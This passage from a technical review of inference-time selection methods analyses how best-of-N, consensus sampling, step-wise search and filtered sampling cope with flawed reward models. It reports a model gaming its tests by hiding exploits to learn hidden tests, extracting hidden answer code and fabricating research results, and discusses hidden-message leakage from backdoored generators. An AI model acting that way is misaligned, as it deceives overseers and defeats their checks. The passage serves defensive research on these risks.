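The generators can also be selection policies. In the running example, suppose three best-of-1,000 policies share a base policy but use different reward models. Each reward model has its own exploits, which make up 0.1% of the base policy's answers and which the other two models score low. Each policy returns its own exploits 63% of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 practically never accepts these exploits, because the other two policies almost never return them. It can accept good answers, which all three policies return equally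 often. With R = 10, it abstains 1% of the time and otherwise has a true reward of 0.90. To compute the acceptance probabilities, the developer needs only each answer's probability ratio under each policy, which depends on the score's rank and can be estimated from a large sample. If all three reward models had the same exploits, consensus sampling would return them 63% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues mention a similar limit, which is that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training) often works on many models at once. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger in only one generator gains little. The guarantee also covers one answer at a time, so the risk adds up over repeated use. Each answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a hidden message beyond what the safe generators would reveal, or 2.3 bits at R = 4.

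### How much overlap the generators need

The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the average of the s smallest probabilities the generators give an answer, summed over all possible answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method has a lower worst-case risk factor without abstaining more often. But if only half of the generators are safe, the others can make Z tiny by giving zero probability to every normal answer, which forces the algorithm to abstain.

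With a safe majority, Z depends on the overlap between safe generators. The overlap between two generators is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never produce the same answer. For k = 3 and s = 2, Z is at least half the overlap, so with an overlap of 0.2 the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R, or 35% at R = 10. Getting this limit below 1% takes R = 44, which raises the risk bound to 44 times the safe generators' average risk.

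Long answers make this much harder because small differences between generators accumulate. Suppose two safe generators differ only in how often they choose the longer of two possible wordings, one 50% of the time and the other 60%. If the choices are independent, the overlap is about 31% after 100 choices and only 2% after 500. Guaranteeing less than 1% abstention after 500 choices would take almost 400 rounds. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model tends to continue in the style it has started, which reduces the problem, but they cite experiments in which even models trained in the same way had little overlap. They suggest training models towards a common distribution, or having a small trusted model write the answer with short hints from larger ones. The method is more practical for short answers such as yes-or-no decisions.

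Their image experiment avoided the problem because two of the three sources were the same ordinary image model and so overlapped completely. The third hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Across 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number, and abstention fell from 37% at R = 1 to 0% at R = 4. With so few prompts, the true rate of returning such images could still be as high as 12%. The third source was also easy to catch, because it gave probability 1 to its own image and 0 to all others. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check.

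### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains, called Reliable Consensus Sampling. It stores every rejected answer along with its acceptance probability. If all R rounds fail, it keeps the s stored answers with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all of them if there are fewer than s. For each one, it sums the k − s largest probabilities that the generators assign to it, and it returns the answer with the largest sum.

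This adds a term to the risk bound, equal to (1 − Z)^R times the chance that the final choice is harmful. The paper treats the term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially with R, but when the generators overlap little, it stays large at any practical R. If k = 3, s = 2 and R = 2, the generators have almost no overlap, and the unsafe one always writes the same harmful answer, then ordinary consensus sampling almost always abstains. The new variant returns the harmful answer whenever it is among the two candidates, because one generator gives it probability 1. This happens 56% of the time, whereas picking a generator at random would return the harmful answer 33% of the time.

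The paper's experiments used simulated unsafe generators and measured how often the final answer came from a safe generator, counting abstentions as failures. The new variant did far better on this measure, but the comparison changes when abstentions and unsafe answers are counted separately.

| Unsafe generators | Method | Answer from a safe generator | Answer from an unsafe generator | No answer |
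|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| A minority | Reliable variant | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half | Reliable variant | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Colluding | Reliable variant | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The variant returned many more answers from safe generators, but also 1.6 to 2.2 times as many from unsafe generators. The variant is the better choice if a missing answer is about as bad as a harmful one. For hidden messages or planted security flaws, where a harmful answer is much worse than none, the original algorithm was safer in all three settings.

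## Which assumptions fail in practice

Each guarantee holds only under its own assumptions. The table shows which of six common ones each method's guarantee needs.

| Method | Error size on this prompt | Coverage | Bounded scores | A suitable setting | True-reward samples | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Yes | Yes | Yes | N | No | No |
| Soft best-of-N | Yes | Yes | Yes | λ | No | No |
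| HedgeTune | No | No | No | Found by tuning | Yes | No |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Yes | Yes | Yes | β | No | No |
| Quantilizer | Average harm only | No | No | q | No | No |
| Uncertainty penalty | Yes, for every answer | No | No | γ | No | No |
| Caution | Yes | No | No | Penalty weight | No | Yes |
| Average of many reward models | Yes | No | Yes | β | No | Yes |
| Consensus sampling | Average harm of the safe generators | Overlap between generators | No | R and s | No | No |

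A developer can bound scores by clipping them, but the other assumptions are harder to satisfy. Reward models tend to share errors, and true-reward samples become outdated when users' prompts change. The bounds also depend on the size of the error on the prompt at hand, while a developer usually knows only an average over many prompts. Suppose exploits occur on one prompt in 100 and make up 10% of the answers there. The average squared error over all prompts is 0.001, as in the running example, but on the affected prompt it is 0.1. With a coverage of 10, the main term in the bound for InferenceTimePessimism, √(C·ε²), then rises from 0.1 to 1, and the bound guarantees nothing.

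Most of the methods also assume that the base policy rarely produces exploits, that selection happens once among complete answers, and that each answer has a single true reward. The table leaves out these assumptions.

### A base policy that often exploits

Suppose 30% of the base policy's answers are exploits and the reward model scores them highest. Best-of-10 then returns an exploit 97% of the time. A cap of 20 on the probability ratio limits exploits to 20 times their base rate, which is 600% here, so it guarantees nothing. That cap guarantees that exploits make up less than 10% of returned answers only if their base rate is below 0.5%.

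Gentler selection doesn't help either. If the running example is changed to 30% exploits, 10% good answers and 60% mediocre ones, a random answer has an expected true reward of 0.39. Any method whose probability ratio never decreases as the score rises can at best match that, and only by not selecting at all. Soft best-of-N, the chi-squared method and quantilizers all meet this condition, so none of them can beat a random answer at any strength.

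Common exploits are at least easy to detect. Ten answers with known true rewards would include an exploit 97% of the time, and a developer who saw several exploits could stop selecting by that score.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance that best-of-N finds an exploit depends on how often the base policy produces it and on the number of draws. Best-of-N needs 693 draws for at least a 50% chance of finding an exploit with a base probability of 0.1%, but only two if the base probability is 30%.

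Recent models exploit their tests. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model cheated and fabricated research results, according to the trade publication R&D World.

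METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For this model, the estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) when runs with cheating were left out. METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. It doesn't give the share of runs that involved cheating, so the 30% above is only an illustration. It believes that prompts and task wording also influence the rate.

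If a developer selects attempts using the same tests that the model can cheat, cheats limit resampling just as false positives do in code generation. If 5% of attempts are honest solutions and 10% are successful cheats, resampling until an attempt passes returns a cheat two times out of three.

### Selection at every step

Many systems select among candidates while the model is still writing. They divide a solution into steps, sample several continuations at each step, score the partial solutions, often with a process reward model, and keep the best.

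Best-of-4 at a single step makes a continuation at most four times as likely. Over ten steps these limits multiply, so a complete answer can become up to 4^10, or about a million, times as likely. Best-of-4 over complete answers needs the same amount of generated text but makes an answer at most four times as likely.

Suppose an exploit requires ten choices, and the base policy makes each one half the time. Its base probability is about 0.1%, as in the running example. If the scorer favours the exploit at every step, best-of-4 at each step makes each choice 94% of the time and completes the exploit 52% of the time, compared with 0.4% for best-of-4 over complete answers. Step-by-step selection is attractive because it gives the same boost to a correct solution that depends on ten right choices.

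*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses how scoring errors build up. Sampling from the tilted distribution step by step requires the value of each partial answer, which is the average weight of its completions under the base policy. In soft selection, a completion's weight is exp(λ·r̂). With exact values, stepwise sampling can be exponentially more efficient than sampling complete answers, because the ratio of tilted to base probability may be at most 2 at every step and still reach 2^H for an answer of H steps.

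In practice, the developer has only estimates. In one of the paper's examples, an answer is a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the target is a random string without *c*. The scorer overrates every partial string that ends in *a* by a small factor. With an error of 10%, step-by-step sampling chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The actual and target distributions then differ on about 19% of their probability after 100 steps, 55% after 1,000 and 98% after 10,000. All the strings still avoid *c*, so the error distorts the distribution without producing a wrong answer.

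In another example, step-by-step sampling loses reward even though the estimated values are never off by more than a factor of 2. Each step is a 0 or a 1, and the reward is the share of ones. The scorer works correctly but one step late, so it gives both options the same value at every step. Sampling then returns the base policy's answers, with an average reward of 0.50, compared with 0.73 for the target distribution.

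### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, called VGB, lets the sampler delete steps. It treats partial answers as the nodes of a tree and moves between them at random:

1. With probability ½, stay at the current partial answer.
2. Otherwise, either add a step or delete the last one. The weight for adding a step is its base probability times the estimated value of the longer answer. The weight for deleting is the estimated value of the current answer.
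3. After a fixed number of moves, return the current answer if it is complete, and start again if it isn't.

In the example with the late scorer, a bad step lowers the estimated value one step later, and the sampler can then go back. Theorem 4.1 assumes that every estimated value is within a constant factor of the true one and that the weights of complete answers are exact. Under these assumptions, the distribution of complete answers comes as close to the target as desired, and the remaining error doesn't grow with length. The sampler needs about H³ moves for an answer of H steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about a million for 100 steps. A modified version needs about H².

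"Exact" here means exact relative to the weight the developer chose, which may come from a faulty reward model. VGB prevents errors in the step scores from accumulating, but it still returns exploits as often as the tilted distribution does.

The condition on step scores is also stronger than the one for complete answers. InferenceTimePessimism needs only a small mean squared error, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for step scores, no efficient algorithm can guarantee useful results from a small mean squared error in the logarithm of the values alone. A weaker version of their theorem allows large errors on some partial answers if certain averages under the target distribution stay small. It guarantees only that most answers from the target keep a reasonable probability, and the number of moves grows with H⁵.

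The experiments were small. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the target distribution of test lengths better than step-by-step sampling, with an error of 70 compared with 92. The two methods did about equally well on the types of values in the tests. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits mostly require extra computation.

### Search with a noisy step scorer

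Beam search keeps several partial solutions at a time. With a beam width of k, it generates k continuations of each of the k partial solutions and keeps the k highest-scoring of the k² candidates. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 5,975 questions from ten subjects with two scorers. One was perplexity, which measures how predictable a model's text is under its own probabilities, and the other was a process reward model trained on mathematics. The table shows the change in accuracy from a single sample to a beam width of 4.

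| Language model | Perplexity | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

Whether search helped therefore depended on the scorer. The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of benefit, because Llama's drop of 5.4 points under perplexity scoring is only about 1.5 standard errors, after its standard error grew from 1.3 points to 3.4. Widths above 4 took too much computation to test, so search with the process reward model may still lose accuracy at larger widths.

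Dalal and colleagues explain the results with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates,

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)),

where Δ is the quality gap between correct and incorrect candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the scoring noise. They assume one correct candidate and independent normal noise. At Δ = σ the formula gives 2.6, and at Δ = 2σ it gives 8.4. Beyond n, the best incorrect candidate is expected to outscore the correct one.

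With ten candidates and Δ = σ, selection still finds the correct one 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. Best-of-N accuracy never declines when errors are independent and normal with equal variance, so a real decline must have another cause, such as a certain kind of wrong step systematically getting better perplexity scores.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, extend the analysis to many steps. They call a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the right answer, and prove a lower bound on the chance that greedy search, which keeps only the top candidate, picks a nonviable one. A wrong choice is permanent, so the risks compound. If each step has at least a 2% risk, at most 36% of 50-step searches stay viable. But random sampling also has to avoid a wrong choice at every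 step, so compounding alone doesn't show that selection makes matters worse. Joo and Klabjan cite more direct evidence from earlier experiments, in which search guided by process reward models did worse than best-of-N, and the gap widened with depth.

Their remedy keeps a varied set of partial solutions. It chooses the m candidates with the highest value of

sum of their scores − B·√(sum of the similarities between all pairs, counting each candidate with itself).

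B measures how large the scoring errors can be. If similar partial solutions have similar errors, the second term is the largest total error that the chosen set could have. Suppose two near-identical candidates score 0.90 and 0.89, an unrelated one scores 0.80, and the method can keep two. With B = 0.2, the near-identical pair gets 1.79 − 0.2·√4 = 1.39. The 0.90 candidate and the unrelated one get 1.70 − 0.2·√2 = 1.42, so the method keeps the second pair.

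Joo and Klabjan report average improvements of 17–35% over ordinary search with a process reward model, and their method beat the baselines in 14 of 16 settings. If only one candidate survives each step, every candidate gets the same penalty, B, so the method offers no protection. It also doesn't limit the probability ratio of a complete answer.

### A safety filter that accepts some unsafe answers

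Developers often remove unsafe answers before choosing the one with the highest reward score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* examines safety hacking, in which the safety filter mistakenly passes an unsafe answer and the system returns it. Reward maximisation may favour such answers once they are in the pool.

If 1% of the base policy's answers are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the method returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% of the time at N = 500. A more accurate filter only increases the number of samples needed for this to happen. If such answers make up one in 10,000, about 30,000 samples are enough for a 95% chance of returning one.

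Selection can favor unsafe answers even when their average score is no higher. In a simulation, 39% of answers were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejected the rest. The unsafe answers had a true reward of 0.2, against 0.8 for the safe ones, but the noise in their scores was five times as large. Unsafe answers made up 2.3% of those returned at N = 1 and 99.96% at N = 8,192.

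The effect was smaller with language models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts that ask for harmful content. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, Beaver 7B scored them, and a separate classifier judged whether the returned answer was unsafe. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. At N = 256, no safe answer passed the filter for only 1.6% of prompts. For another 11.7%, a safe answer passed but an unsafe one scored higher.

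The proposed remedy, constrained pessimistic sampling, applies the chi-squared method to the answers that pass the filter. Let κ be the unsafe share of accepted answers and C the average probability ratio of the final policy relative to them. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is then at most

κ + √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ)).

For κ = 2.5% and C = 2, this is 18% at any N. The method can't reduce the risk to zero, because it has no information about which accepted answers are unsafe.

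Switching to a better reward model helped more than hedging is guaranteed to help. When the researchers replaced Beaver with a Skywork model and kept the same answers and filter decisions, the unsafe share under best-of-256 fell to 6.8%, below its starting point. With the Skywork scores, constrained pessimistic sampling returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, so hedging did slightly worse than choosing the top-scoring answer. The safety classifier is imperfect, and the researchers don't treat its judgments as ground truth. Their theory assumes independent, complete answers and doesn't cover step-by-step search.

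### Robots that select repeatedly

Robot control combines an imperfect scorer with repeated selection. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* tests a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements for a simulated robot, which handles household objects while avoiding obstacles and human hands. Every five control steps, the model proposes up to 75 short movements, a simulator predicts their results, and the robot carries out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. An episode of up to 200 control steps can include 40 selections. The limit of 75 per selection then compounds to 75^40, or about 10^75, which makes a whole-episode bound meaningless.

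The researchers added three kinds of error to the simulator that scores the movements: random noise of 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, and one that responded too strongly. Over 60 task cases, selection still helped a little on average, with the share of episodes completed safely rising from 43.8% at N = 1 to 47.0% at N = 75, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator.

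Performance fell as N rose in some groups of tasks. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion on the hardest human-safety tasks dropped from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the results, and the predicted reward fell there too, so the drop isn't a clear case of reward hacking. A task with a frying pan is a better example. As N rose from 5 to 75, the predicted reward of the chosen movements rose from 0.12 to 0.20, while their reward in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

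The study also tried soft selection with N = 75 and four values of the inverse temperature λ, after dividing the scores by their typical spread. The table shows the setting the researchers highlight for each error.

| Simulator error | λ | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft | Violations, top score | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 2 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
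| Arm too weak | 16 | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 8 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

No single λ was best on both measures for every error type. The gains in safe completion are uncertain. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so a difference of 4 points is only about 1.5 standard errors, and choosing the best of four settings after the fact exaggerates the gain. Soft selection with the weak arm did better than top-score selection with the accurate simulator. This could be chance, but the five-step score may also be a poor guide to the whole task even when the simulator is accurate.

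The researchers also tuned the weights on safety and progress, as in SLOP. For the two arm errors, they tuned on three task cases and tested on the other 57. With the weak arm, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%. A calibration set this small may not resemble later tasks. For position noise, tuning set the safety weight to zero. Safe completion rose slightly, but so did violations.

### When there is no single true reward

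Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. Regret and reward-model error have no clear meaning here, since both are measured against a true reward.

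*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to another. It treats selection as a game in which two policies each produce an answer, and the policy whose answer is preferred wins. A Nash equilibrium is a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. In the example, this policy returns each answer a third of the time.

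Their method, Best-of-Nash, has three steps:

1. Draw N answers from the base policy.
2. Estimate the preference between every pair.
3. Find the equilibrium among these N answers by linear programming, and sample an answer from it.

They measure success by the duality gap. If the strongest opponent beats the policy with probability w, the gap is 2w − 1, so it is zero at an equilibrium and never exceeds 1. Theorem 1 states that the gap is at most

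3·ε·C_uni

if N is at least 4·C_uni·ln(2/ε). Here ε is the root mean squared error of the preference model on random pairs of answers. C_uni is the largest coverage that any policy could have, which is 1 divided by the probability of the base policy's rarest answer.

With three equally common answers, C_uni is 3. If the error is 0.05, the gap is at most 0.45, so no opponent wins more than 72.5% of the time. This guarantee requires 45 samples. The bound is useless for free text. If the base policy gives each token in a 100-token answer a probability of 50%, C_uni is at least 2^100, or about 10^30.

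Hosseini and colleagues also prove that for small ε no method can guarantee a gap below ε·C_uni/(2√2) on every problem, so the worst-case gap must grow at least linearly with C_uni. With a single true reward, the best guaranteed bound on the gap grows only with the square root of coverage, and it depends on the coverage of just one chosen comparison policy. Dropping the assumption of a single true reward therefore weakens the guarantee considerably.

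A faster variant, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated updates that favour answers with higher win rates against the current mix. Its bound is 5·ε·C_uni. Both variants need a preference estimate for every pair of answers, or about 2,000 for 64 answers and 500,000 for 1,000.

In the experiments, a language model judged the selected answers against reference answers for 100 prompts from each of three datasets. The table shows win rates at N = 64, counting each draw as half a win.

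| Method | TLDR (summaries) | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

On TLDR, the win rate of Best-of-Nash rose steadily up to N = 64. These results show that selection by preference works, but not that it works when preferences are circular, because a win rate against fixed reference answers doesn't measure the duality gap.

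Best-of-Nash also doesn't prevent reward hacking. If the preference model favours one answer in the sample over all the others, the equilibrium is to return that answer every time. In the running example, if the preference model favoured exploits as the reward model does, Best-of-Nash would be identical to best-of-N, with a true reward of 0.33 at N = 1,000.
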